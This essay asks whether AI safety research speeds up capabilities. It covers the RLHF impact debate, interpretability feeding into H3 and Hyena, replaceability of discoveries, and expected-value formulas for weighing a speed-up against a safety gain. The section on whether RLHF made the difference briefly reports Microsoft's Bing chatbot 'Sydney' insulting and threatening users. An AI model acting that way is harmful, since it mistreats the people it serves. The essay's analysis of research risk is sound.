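The respondent listed as Expert 6 thinks the label "capabilities" reveals little about whether a project is good or bad. Expert 6 cares more about whether it is "AGI-bottleneck" work, which makes progress on plausible obstacles to artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the breadth of human ability). The largest category is anything that makes it more efficient to train large models that understand the world, such as a better network architecture, a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a network during training), or better hardware. Expert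 6 would avoid such work unless it clearly benefits alignment or comes with careful mitigation, and doesn't think career benefits justify it.

Most researchers would pass Expert 6's test, because Expert 6 doesn't count most academic machine learning as bottleneck work. Expert 6 also thinks that applying machine learning to a real-world problem deserves less scrutiny, even if someone could call it capabilities research. Students needn't worry, because the vast majority of their projects don't end up mattering much. If an alignment project also touches a bottleneck, Expert 6 recommends discussing it with others first, and expects that going ahead will usually be right.

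Expert 8, answering the same question, is more sceptical. They say the distinction makes sense in the abstract but is "so fuzzy as to often not be useful" in practice. Work on robustness, generalisation to unfamiliar data and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) plausibly advances both safety and capabilities. Expert 8 also expects some fields that now look like capabilities research to turn out to be essential for safety, as work on aligning existing models did.

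The two experts disagree less than it seems, because Expert 8's examples are whole fields and Expert 6 agrees that such labels are a poor guide. A researcher can ask whether a particular training procedure makes large models cheaper to train without first deciding whether robustness counts as safety. But the bottleneck test requires a forecast of what is holding AI back, and Expert 6 doesn't explain how to make one. The test works best for projects far from any plausible bottleneck, which are also the least worrying projects.

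### When safety work leads to release

A safety project can increase risk even if it doesn't advance capabilities. According to Expert 8, a gain in safety may hide evidence of a later problem, or it may encourage someone to deploy a model that had been too risky.

A company might release a system only if it thinks the chance of a disaster is below 1%. If its new system has a 3% chance, it holds the system back. If safety researchers then reduce the chance to 0.9%, the company releases it. The system is now much safer, but the public's risk from it has risen from zero to 0.9%. A company may well set its limit too high from the public's point of view, because most of the people a disaster would harm are neither its owners nor its customers.

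If the company would have released the system anyway, the same research cuts the risk from 3% to 0.9%. Let q be the probability of that. The expected risk is 3% × q without the research and 0.9% with it, so the research reduces risk only if q is greater than 0.3. This calculation leaves out the benefits of the system and the possibility that a less careful rival releases something worse in the meantime.

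The problem is worse if a fix hides evidence of the remaining risk. Suppose the researchers' fix removes the small, frequent failures that had alarmed the company but not the rare, serious one. The company would then believe the risk is 0.9% when it is still 3%.

Hendrycks and Mazeika consider the objection that safety work creates a false sense of safety. They reply that many companies had no credible safety effort in 2022, and that the field should be on guard in future. In the example, careless companies have a q close to 1, and safety work helps when it reaches them. The reply becomes weaker as companies make release depend on safety tests, because a researcher's improvement is then more likely to lead a company to release. For safety research to do harm this way, a company must be cautious enough to wait without the improvement but still too ready to release once it has it, so we shouldn't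 conclude that safety research is usually harmful.

### How well do people judge proposals?

All these tests rely on someone judging a project before it happens. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides some evidence on how much experienced researchers agree when they judge plans for safety research.

Baig and colleagues had an AI model write 135 proposals and recruited ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience. Four of the researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing it with a partner. The team then measured how often one pair's preferences matched those of the other pair, which had not taken part in that discussion. Before discussion, the pairs agreed 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, agreement was 49% overall and 68% for judgments in which the researcher reported strong confidence,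 so discussion alone did not improve agreement.

A test for AI models was limited to 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. Estimated human agreement on these clearer cases was 77%. The best AI model chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time.

The schedule gave the researchers about six minutes to assess each proposal alone and four more to discuss it, and a commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. Nobody checked whether the preferred proposals led to better research. The researchers were also judging overall quality, and spillover into capabilities may be easier or harder to judge. Still, if specialists disagree this much about which of two safety projects is better, one researcher's confident forecast of her own project's side effects deserves some suspicion.

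She might ask an AI model for a second opinion, but its answer can depend heavily on how she words the request. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested whether models can tell sound research proposals from weak ones. With a standard prompt, the open model LLaMA-3.3-70B recognised all the sound proposals but only 5.4% of the weak ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it recognised 55.6% of the weak proposals but only 74.4% of the sound ones.

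### Testing the fog project

The fog researcher would have to tick at least three of the questionnaire's four boxes about capabilities. Object detection is ordinary capabilities research, more robust features help with classification in general, and her safety gain comes from a better detector. But much of computer vision would get the same ticks, so they are little more than a reason to look more closely.

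The correlations help even less. Among the vision results, ImageNet-A is probably the closest to fog, since it contains natural pictures that models find hard. Its 97.9% correlation suggests that general progress in vision may also improve detection in fog. If so, her detector will save lives mainly in the years before that happens.

The bottleneck test separates the two parts of her project. A pedestrian detector for fog is a real-world application, and Expert 6 would tell her to go ahead with it. The training procedure is different because it might also make large models cheaper to train.

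The detector's effect on safety also depends on how it is deployed. A taxi company might keep its driverless cars off the road in dense fog because they can't see pedestrians. If it starts sending them out because they have her detector, they will hit a few people in fog, where before they hit none. But the total number of people hit may still fall if the passengers would otherwise have driven themselves.

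Once she has a working version of the training procedure, she can get better evidence than any of these forecasts by training the same network with and without it, using the same data and the same amount of computing. She can then compare the results on foggy streets, clear streets and ImageNet. Because only the procedure differs, the comparison tests its effect directly, which correlations across other people's models can't do. If detection improves by ten points in fog and ImageNet accuracy stays the same, she has some evidence that the spillover is small. If the procedure lets the network reach its old ImageNet accuracy with half the data, she has good reason to worry about spillover.

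She could also try the procedure on a small language model, which is closer to what Expert 6 has in mind. A failure would be reassuring, though methods that fail on small models sometimes work on large ones. If the procedure worked, she would have made the discovery she was afraid of and would have to decide whom to tell.

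## How much can one project speed up the field?

The best-documented case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to turn a language model into ChatGPT. It probably sped up the field by somewhere between a few days and two months. Paul Christiano helped develop the method at OpenAI in the hope of making AI safer, and he defends that decision in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). In a footnote he added later, he guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI closer by a few days. A critic's figures imply a month or two for RLHF as a whole. Neither estimate is based on measurement, so the assumptions behind them deserve more attention than the figures themselves.

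### How RLHF works

A newly trained language model continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or five more questions, since both are common on the internet. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers that people have written. RLHF then uses people as judges. The model writes two answers to the same question and a person picks the better one. After many such choices, a second network, the reward model, learns to predict them. It gives each answer a score r, and a standard formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

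P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will pick A 73% of the time. Developers then train the language model to produce answers for which this quantity is high:

r − β·log(p / p₀)

Here p is the probability the model now gives its answer, p₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, and β is a number the developers choose. The second term penalises the model for drifting from its earlier behaviour. Without it, training might lead to strange answers that the reward model scores highly but people would hate.

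The method interested safety researchers because the judges don't have to write good answers or explain what makes one good. Christiano thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people rate its actions and train it towards the ones they rated highly. He expected this to fail eventually, because people can't judge everything a very capable system does. He wanted to work on remedies, such as having AI systems help the judges, but most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical in the first place. RLHF was meant to remove that objection.

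*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that training with human feedback was practical for video games and simulated robots. People had to judge less than 1% of what the programs did. Geoffrey Irving then started a larger OpenAI team that applied the method to language models and finished its first project in 2019. Christiano took over the team when Irving left for DeepMind, and by the time Christiano left in early 2021, some of its members were working on products. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

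### The $10 billion argument

Christiano published his defence two months after ChatGPT came out. He argued that RLHF was not very important to companies' revenue, since imitating good answers worked nearly as well. More generally, he expected safety research to account for a small part of progress in capabilities, because safety researchers are few and are not trying to speed things up.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, was baffled by this. In the comments under Christiano's post, he estimated that ChatGPT was worth about $10 billion of added investment in AI capabilities, mainly because it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. Christiano called the figure unreasonable, and the two argued until they realized they had different totals in mind. Habryka was counting all investment in AI,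 including large technology companies' internal spending, which he guessed would total $200–500 billion in 2023. Ten billion is 2–5% of that, and Christiano said he would probably accept that estimate.

Habryka reached his $10 billion figure by guessing that AI investment varies by about half from year to year, and that about half of that variation depends on which products succeed. That attributed $50–125 billion to the success of products, and he thought ChatGPT could easily account for 8–20% of it. Another commenter doubted the total. If four companies each invested $50 billion, they would have to hire about 55,000 people apiece, given the commenter's assumed salaries and two dollars of equipment for every dollar of pay. The commenter would have guessed $50 billion for all four combined. If the total is smaller, $10 billion is a larger share of it, but it is also less plausible that one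 product added that much.

Christiano then guessed that a 2–5% rise in total investment would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI) forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the rise lasted only a year. Overall, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka put the effect at 8–16 weeks. He multiplied the effect of the extra money by three to five because he expected it to go more directly into building AGI than most AI investment does. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

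These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, and RLHF was one ingredient of it. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which implies that RLHF sped up the field by at least four to eight weeks. One researcher's contribution to RLHF is smaller still. Christiano thought his own work had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent from 2017 to 2020, and 0.3% of those four years is a little over four days. He guessed that this put him among the 100 people who had accelerated AI most, but not in the top ten.

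The counterfactual effects of different people and events can add up to more than the total progress. If two founders start a company and neither could have done it alone, each founder's counterfactual effect is the whole company. So a researcher can't conclude that her own effect is small just because many other people were also necessary. Arguing against Habryka, Christiano raised a version of the objection that the effects of so many people and events would add up to more progress than there has been, but he partly withdrew it.

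Christiano had another reason for not worrying much about a few weeks. He expects most effective safety work to happen when researchers have systems that are close to being dangerous, and he thinks holding back progress early makes later progress faster and more abrupt, because people would underestimate AI for longer and then rush to invest. This is plausible for investment, which can catch up quickly, but it is less convincing as a general rule, because withholding the fog researcher's training procedure doesn't make it easier to discover.

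### Was it RLHF that made the difference?

OpenAI had, almost by accident, run a rough test of whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was crucial. It trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on written demonstrations and on model outputs that people had rated highly. It trained the next model, text-davinci-003, by reinforcement learning against a reward model. If RLHF was crucial, text-davinci-003 should have been much better.

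Christiano had seen direct comparisons that suggested a modest improvement. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try, and because few people had noticed how good language models had already become. He also thought a chatbot trained only on good dialogues would have had much the same effect.

The comparison has several weaknesses. OpenAI may have trained the two models on different data, so RLHF might not be the only difference between them. The older model had already learned from human ratings, so the comparison can show the effect of adding reinforcement learning but not the effect of human feedback as a whole. Impressions also varied. One commenter had gotten poor results from small Turing tests on text-davinci-002 and found ChatGPT clearly better at dialogue from the first day. Another thought ChatGPT was roughly as good as text-davinci-003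 and more annoying.

A more serious problem is that average quality may be the wrong thing to compare. A company that puts its name on a chatbot cares a great deal about its worst answers, especially when users try to provoke them. Habryka soon had an example in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney and insulted and threatened people. He considered it commercially unviable and believed, based on another forum member's guess, that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Someone else in the thread replied that Microsoft had just trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. One commenter suggested that RLHF improves good answers only modestly but does more to prevent bad ones, and that companies decide what to release largely by how well a model avoids bad answers. That would explain both the unimpressive comparison and the commercial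 success. It also fits the mechanism described in the last section, in which safety work leads to release.

### Would someone else have built it?

Habryka argued that RLHF had not been inevitable. He wrote that in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, the only other company to build its own version was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. The gap was nearly two and a half years, which helps his argument. But he overlooked DeepMind's chatbot trained with RLHF, which *Improving Alignment of Dialogue Agents via Targeted Human Judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) described two months before ChatGPT appeared. The paper's senior author, Geoffrey Irving, had started the language-model work at OpenAI, so DeepMind is not an independent case either.

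Christiano was sure that somebody would eventually have used RLHF. He pointed to John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had moved to language models after GPT-3's success, and Christiano thought he would have used RLHF or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have been talked out of it.

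The main ingredients of the 2017 paper's method were not new. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, had already trained programs on people's ratings of the programs' behaviour, so it is hard to believe that the method would otherwise have stayed undiscovered. The earlier work doesn't show whether a commercial version would have come months or years later than it did. Later history can't show this either, because once the 2017 paper was out, anyone who might have invented the method independently could read about it instead.

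Replaceability also reduces the good that a project does. If others would have built RLHF anyway, the project helped safety mostly by making RLHF available earlier. Christiano found this the most compelling argument against his own impact. Most of the follow-up work he had hoped for did not work well on models as large as GPT-3, and his estimate of the model size it would need was off by a factor of about 100. Safety researchers could have waited for others to build RLHF and meanwhile worked on something better suited to small models.

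The 2023 argument left out reasoning models, which came later. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and this has become a major source of capability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after their first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. RLHF teams had built many of the early tools for reinforcement learning on language models. If their work brought reasoning models forward by even a few months, all the estimates above are too low. But reinforcement learning is much older than RLHF, and OpenAI had experts in it who were not working on safety.

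### Induction heads, H3 and Hyena

Interpretability contributed to the design of two new models, though it seems an unlikely source of capabilities because its purpose is to understand existing ones.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied induction heads, a small mechanism inside transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models. If a name such as "Mary Okafor" has appeared in a text and "Mary" comes up again, an induction head finds what followed the first "Mary" and raises the probability of "Okafor". The researchers, who worked at Anthropic, argued that such heads might account for much of a model's ability to learn from the text it is given.

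Transformers do this with attention, a procedure that compares every word with every earlier word. Doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons, so long texts require a lot of computation. State-space models avoid this by carrying forward a running summary, but they were worse at language. Fu, Dao and colleagues investigated why in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022). They based a simple test on the behaviour of induction heads and added a related one, associative recall, in which a model must store several pairs and retrieve the right partner. Existing state-space models did poorly on these tests, while attention solved them. The team then designed a layer called H3 that could store a word and compare it with later ones. A model made of H3 layers plus two attention layers predicted text slightly better than a transformer of the same size.

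Poli, Massaroli and colleagues used similar tests to design a successor, described in *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023). The successor matched a transformer's quality with 20% less computing on passages of about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and its central operation ran 100 times as fast as attention on passages of 64,000 tokens.

Interpretability research therefore did help people design more efficient models within a year of publication. It gave them a good diagnostic test, though they might have managed without it. Graves, Wayne and Danihelka had already used associative recall to test a new kind of network in *Neural Turing Machines* (2014), so half of the diagnosis was available to anyone. Much of the speed came from clever programming unrelated to induction heads. Attention remains standard in the field, although several companies have released models that combine it with later state-space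 layers. The leading companies mostly keep their designs secret, so it is impossible to say how much they gained. A fair guess is that withholding the induction-head paper would have delayed one line of architecture research by weeks, and most of that research has not yet had much effect.

### A few large innovations

People discuss RLHF and H3 because they influenced later work, but most projects have less influence. *How Popular Is Your Paper?* (Redner, 1998) counted the citations that 783,339 scientific papers published in 1981 had received by 1997. Nearly half had none, while 64 had more than 1,000 each. Citations are a poor measure of practical effect, but there is no reason to think that practical effects are more evenly spread.

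Algorithmic progress in AI looks even more lopsided. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without various well-known innovations and found that these explained less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations in the literature added less than another tenfold, which left most of the estimated gain unexplained.

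Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with the older networks they replaced, at several sizes, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing. Extrapolating to the largest training runs, they could account for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain, most of it from the switch to transformers. The exact share is uncertain because it depends on a long extrapolation from small experiments. Still, the result suggests that one invention mattered more than hundreds of others combined. Eight people at Google published the transformer in 2017 as a better way to do machine translation.

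Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient on a small run and four times as efficient on a run 100,000 times larger. The fog researcher can only afford small runs, so if her procedure gives a gain of a few percent on her university's computers, she can't infer that a company would gain only a few percent. The effect of scale also makes it harder to say who is responsible for the gain, because much of it appears only once somebody pays for the larger run.

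The typical effect is therefore much smaller than the average effect. If a field of 10,000 researchers produces one year of progress every year, an equal share would be 53 minutes per researcher per year. But most researchers don't speed up the field at all, a few speed it up by days, and occasionally someone speeds it up by much more. Christiano's few days over four years would put him far above the average in such a field, as he supposed. Whether a researcher should worry about the rare large result depends on its expected value, which accounts for both its probability and its size.

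### Discoveries made twice

David Krueger's estimate that someone else would do the same work within six months came from his own experience. Historians and sociologists have studied the question more systematically, though rarely in computer science.

Merton's *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) describes 264 discoveries that two or more people made independently. Of these, 179 had exactly two discoverers. About a fifth of those pairs made their discoveries within a year of each other, and about a third made them ten or more years apart. On those figures, six months would be too short an estimate of the gap for most discoveries. However, Merton's cases span several centuries, and news now travels faster. His method also misses scientists who were a year from a result when a rival published, because they usually drop the work and are never recorded as second discoverers.

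In *Competition in Science*, Hagstrom (1974) found that nearly two thirds of the scientists he surveyed had been beaten to publishing a result at least once in their careers. But a career includes many projects, and being beaten on one is only weak evidence about how replaceable the others were.

*Scooped!* (Hill and Stein, 2025) has better data on timing. Biologists who work out the structure of a protein deposit it in a shared database, which keeps it confidential until they release it, for up to a year. Hill and Stein could therefore identify races in which a second team had already deposited its structure when the first team's became public. Without the winner, these structures would have become public about a year later at most. The study selected close races, though, and many other structures had only one team working on them.

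Machine learning has had races at least as close. Two groups published the variational autoencoder, an influential method for generating images and other data, within a month of each other around the end of 2013. New versions of YOLO also followed quickly after Redmon stopped, but this is a looser example because his successors continued his work instead of duplicating it. These cases make the six-month estimate believable for crowded topics. There is almost no evidence about unusual ideas, because records of multiple discovery don't include ideas that nobody else has had.

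### What changes when AI does the research

Evidence from before 2025 is a poor guide to how soon a company could now use or rediscover an idea, because algorithms appear to matter more than they did then and AI systems now help improve them.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) attributes most of the recent growth in model capabilities to algorithmic progress. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) had estimated that algorithmic efficiency was improving about sixfold a year, but that figure is a total and doesn't show whether the improvement came from a few inventions or many small ones.

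If building a powerful model takes less computing, more people can use a published idea. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worries that this undermines plans to publish algorithmic advances while governments monitor the large computing centres needed to exploit them. Vladimir Nesov, another forum member, replied that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models but perhaps not the strongest, which may have taken considerably more computing.

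Meanwhile, agents now do some of the research. OpenAI estimated in November 2026 that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. But the agents still failed 75% of the time at writing complex code for running models, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers now produce eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, though writing much more code doesn't necessarily mean learning much more.

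It is not clear how far all this has accelerated progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes METR's estimate that AI was responsible for 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. He uses a model in which progress depends on both labour and the computing power available for experiments:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

If agents double the effective labour and nothing else changes, progress speeds up by a factor of 1.46. It doubles only if computing power doubles too. Tadepalli argues that a company with faster researchers would buy more computing power for them, and that accounting for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that now includes a discussion of METR's findings, suggests that Anthropic may simply have had its own jump from large-scale reinforcement learning,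 about a year after OpenAI did. METR acknowledged that much of its evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Other measurements are just as hard to interpret. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the ability of OpenAI's models to predict text had improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. But Radar Digital notes that broader indicators of capability did not accelerate to match.

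Suppose the fog researcher's procedure lets a company get 10% more out of the same computing power. A 22,000-fold improvement over eleven years is about 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate the field gains 10% in about 38 days. At sixfold a year, it takes 19 days, so the same discovery now saves half as much time. Its advantage also ends sooner. If another group, or another group's agents, would have found the procedure six months later, she has put the field 19 days ahead for six months. She brings a dangerous system forward only if somebody builds it during those months, or if the early gain leads to further gains. If agents would have found the procedure in six weeks instead, the lead would last about three quarters less time.

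On the other hand, early gains are now more likely to lead to further gains, because better models help with the next round of research. Companies can also adopt ideas faster. A few years ago, an engineer would have had to notice her paper, believe it, and spend some weeks making it work on a large model. Agents can now do much of that work for any number of papers. And if Tadepalli's model is roughly right, a company with plenty of agents will run short of computing power, which her procedure saves.

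Which effect is larger probably depends on how unusual the idea is. Agents are getting good at well-defined tasks, such as tuning a detector for fog, and much ordinary research consists of these, so her effect on that part of the field is shrinking towards zero. OpenAI still relies on people to judge which ideas are worth pursuing, so an idea that few people would think of may be worth more than it used to be, because there is so much cheap labour to develop it. She could test this to some extent by giving several agents the problem without her solution. If they come up with her training procedure, she can assume that other people's agents soon will too.

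## How should a small chance of a harmful breakthrough be weighed against a safety gain?

To compare a safety gain with the risk of a harmful breakthrough, a researcher must measure both in the same unit. The simplest is the probability that AI kills everyone.

Suppose the researcher's safety result has probability r of working and, if it works, lowers the probability of catastrophe by s. Her project then lowers that probability by r × s on average.

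The harm takes more steps. Let q be the chance that the project leads to a breakthrough, and d the number of days by which the breakthrough brings dangerous AI forward. If other people would soon have made the same discovery, most of those days would have gone anyway, so she multiplies d by c, the share for which her project is responsible. The product q × c × d is her average counterfactual speed-up. Finally, h is the probability of catastrophe that each day of earlier arrival adds. She should go ahead if

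r × s > q × c × d × h

This is expected value reasoning: she weighs each outcome by its probability and adds up the results.

### Two sets of numbers

The inputs below are illustrative. In both cases, a year's delay lowers the probability of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, which makes h about 55 in a million per day.

| | Mild case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a breakthrough (q) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
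| Days brought forward (d) | 30 | 180 |
| Share due to her (c) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Average speed-up (q × c × d) | 0.006 days | 0.9 days |
| Added risk of catastrophe | 0.33 in a million | 49 in a million |
| Chance the safety result works (r) | 5% | 5% |
| Cut in risk it must then achieve (s) | 7 in a million | 0.1 percentage points |

The average speed-up is about nine minutes in the mild case and 22 hours in the severe one. The bar for the safety gain is about 150 times higher in the severe case, although no input differs by more than a factor of ten. Two careful people could easily disagree by a factor of ten about each input.

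An average $1 million safety project may not reduce the risk of extinction by as much as seven in a million. A summary of Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* gives an estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety would cut that risk by at least 1 in 100,000. Kosonen, a philosopher, meant this to be conservative. She assumed that AI has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction in the next hundred years and that the money would remove a hundredth of that risk. But a total risk of 0.1% is inconsistent with the example, in which a year's delay removes two percentage points. The summary puts the median expert estimate at 5%, which fits the example better. With that figure, $1 billion removes 500 in a million, and a $1 million project removes 0.5 in a million if each dollar buys the same amount of safety. The average project would then remove slightly more risk than the 0.33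 in a million it adds in the mild case, but about a hundred times less than it adds in the severe case.

Replaceability reduces the safety gain as well as the harm, so s should count only the part of the gain that is due to her. If c is 0.2 for both, it cancels out, and the safety result would have to cut risk by 33 in a million instead of 7.

### Pedestrians and drones

The fog researcher can compare her safety gain with the added risk by counting both in lives. If a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, an added risk of 0.33 in a million is equivalent to about 2,600 expected deaths. If her detector has an even chance of working, it would have to save about 5,300 people when it works to make up for that, which is a large number for a detector that helps only in fog. By this calculation, an average speed-up of nine minutes can outweigh saving a thousand pedestrians. Either ordinary researchers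 are doing far more harm than they realise, or the inputs or the method are wrong.

Nearly all of the expected harm comes from her training procedure, which might improve general models. If she tuned an existing detector instead, q would fall to almost zero, and the work would be justified even if it saved far fewer lives.

Misuse needs its own term. Let u be the chance that someone misuses the result, m the size of the harm if they do, and v the share of that harm that they could not have done without her. The condition becomes

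r × s > q × c × d × h + u × v × m

Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that someone uses her detector in drone attacks that kill 200 people, half of whom would have survived if the attackers had used another detector. That comes to 10 expected deaths, which is small beside 2,600. Misuse becomes the larger term if she thinks a year's delay is worth less than about 0.008 percentage points. It is also larger if she narrows the work, because a tuned detector may be useless to people who train language models but still good enough for a drone. And it is larger in fields where misuse could kill millions. A 1 in 10,000 chance of enabling a pandemic that kills 100 million people comes to 10,000 expected deaths.

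Some people will reject this exchange rate because they think supplying a weapon to a killer is worse than adding the same number of expected deaths to a risk everybody shares. They can give misuse extra weight, but in the drone example the weight would have to be more than 260 to reverse the order.

### What is a day of delay worth?

h is the least certain input, and people disagree even about whether it is positive. The figure of 2 percentage points a year would be right if, for example, the risk of catastrophe were 20% and safety research removed a tenth of that risk every year.

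The case for a positive h is that safety research takes time. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, proposed in 2026 that the world delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios for its article *First look* that delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems. Carlsmith rightly adds that time would still matter if AI systems did most of the safety research themselves. But a more efficient training procedure would also make those systems available sooner, so arrival a day earlier might mean losing less than a day's worth of safety research.

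Delay also has costs, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to make people worry about AI in the first place, now emphasises them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 years with it if it cures ageing. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it increases life expectancy as long as

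(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97%. This compares building it now with never building it. When Bostrom allows for waiting while safety improves, the best delay is usually no more than a few years. It is short if safety research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, and also if it is very slow, because waiting achieves little.

For the fog researcher, the size of the risk matters less than how quickly it is falling. Carlsmith compares that rate with the harm of waiting. If only people alive today count, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than 0.75 percentage points, because about 0.75% of them die each year. If the goal is humanity's survival, the delay must lower the risk by more than the chance of some other catastrophe that year, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, which he puts at roughly 0.1%. He thinks safety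 research could easily lower the risk by more than either amount each year for at least a few years.

Bostrom's model overstates by a factor of about three how many people would die during a delay of days or months. It converts an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the population a year. The constant rate may be a fair simplification for a delay of several decades, because the people now alive would grow old during that time.

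The following table subtracts the cost of waiting from the benefit, in percentage points per year.

| What counts | Cost of waiting | Net value if AI risk falls by 2 points | Net value if it falls by 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present people, at today's death rate | 0.75 | +1.25 | −0.25 |
| Present people, at Bostrom's death rate | 2.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Humanity's survival | 0.1 | +1.9 | +0.4 |

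The losses are upper limits, since they assume that AI would go well and end the other dangers as soon as it arrived. A net value of 1.25 points lowers the threshold in the mild case from 7 in a million to about 4. If the net value is negative, a breakthrough does good on average, so the researcher has no reason to slow down to avoid one.

People who care about future generations should therefore usually prefer some delay, unless they think that safety research is making almost no progress or that waiting is becoming much more dangerous. Bostrom doesn't dispute this. His paper *Optimal timing for superintelligence* considers only the interests of people now alive, and he mentions in it that he showed in 2003 that even very long delays could be best for humanity as a whole. In comments on the forum version, he wrote that he would not argue that considering only people now alive is the correct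 view.

People alive today also disagree with one another. In the model, the old and the sick gain most from an early launch because they can't wait for a safer one. Yet in *Full speed ahead*, the statistician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who want to survive should accept an even higher risk. If such people control the launch, they might not use extra time for safety even when humanity would benefit.

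The timing of the lost days also matters. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study a system that is ready to launch, so in some of his scenarios the best plan is to hurry until then and pause afterwards ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). Paul Christiano gave a similar reason for not worrying much about his work on RLHF. If they are right, losing a day now does little harm as long as developers do pause later. The fog researcher can't make them pause, and the less she trusts them to do it, the closer h should be to its full value.

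Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists other reasons people have given her for thinking speed is safe: faster work now might make progress smoother, or force it to be slower later. She thinks many of the usual arguments against slowing down are at least partly wrong, and that the first guess about whether to try it should be a strong "probably". She also suspects that people tend to treat any delay that can't last forever as no delay at all. The formula avoids this mistake by counting a six-day delay as six days.

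Many objections to a pause don't apply to a single researcher. Bostrom warns that a pause could drive research underground, push it into the military, or require a powerful control apparatus to enforce it, and Carlsmith worries about concentrating power and losing ground to authoritarian states. A computer vision researcher who withholds a training procedure is unlikely to cause any of these problems. Delay is probably easier to defend for her than for governments, although she can achieve very little of it.

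### Rare, large results

The formula treats a breakthrough as one event of one size, but real projects have a range of possible effects. Suppose the possibilities for hers look like this, before any allowance for replaceability:

| Speed-up | Chance | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 0 |
| 1 day | 0.9% | 0.009 days |
| 30 days | 0.09% | 0.027 days |
| 1,000 days | 0.01% | 0.1 days |

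The average is 0.136 days, and nearly three quarters of it comes from the last row, the one she knows least about. If the chance of a 1,000-day speed-up is 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the average falls by two thirds. If it is 1 in 1,000, the average is almost eight times as high.

A researcher who has never seen a colleague's project transform the field has learned something about typical projects but very little about the average speed-up. If she looked up what became of 1,000 similar projects, there would be a 90% chance that none of them had produced a 1,000-day speed-up. In that case, the true average would be nearly four times her estimate, and she couldn't detect the error because the sample would look ordinary.

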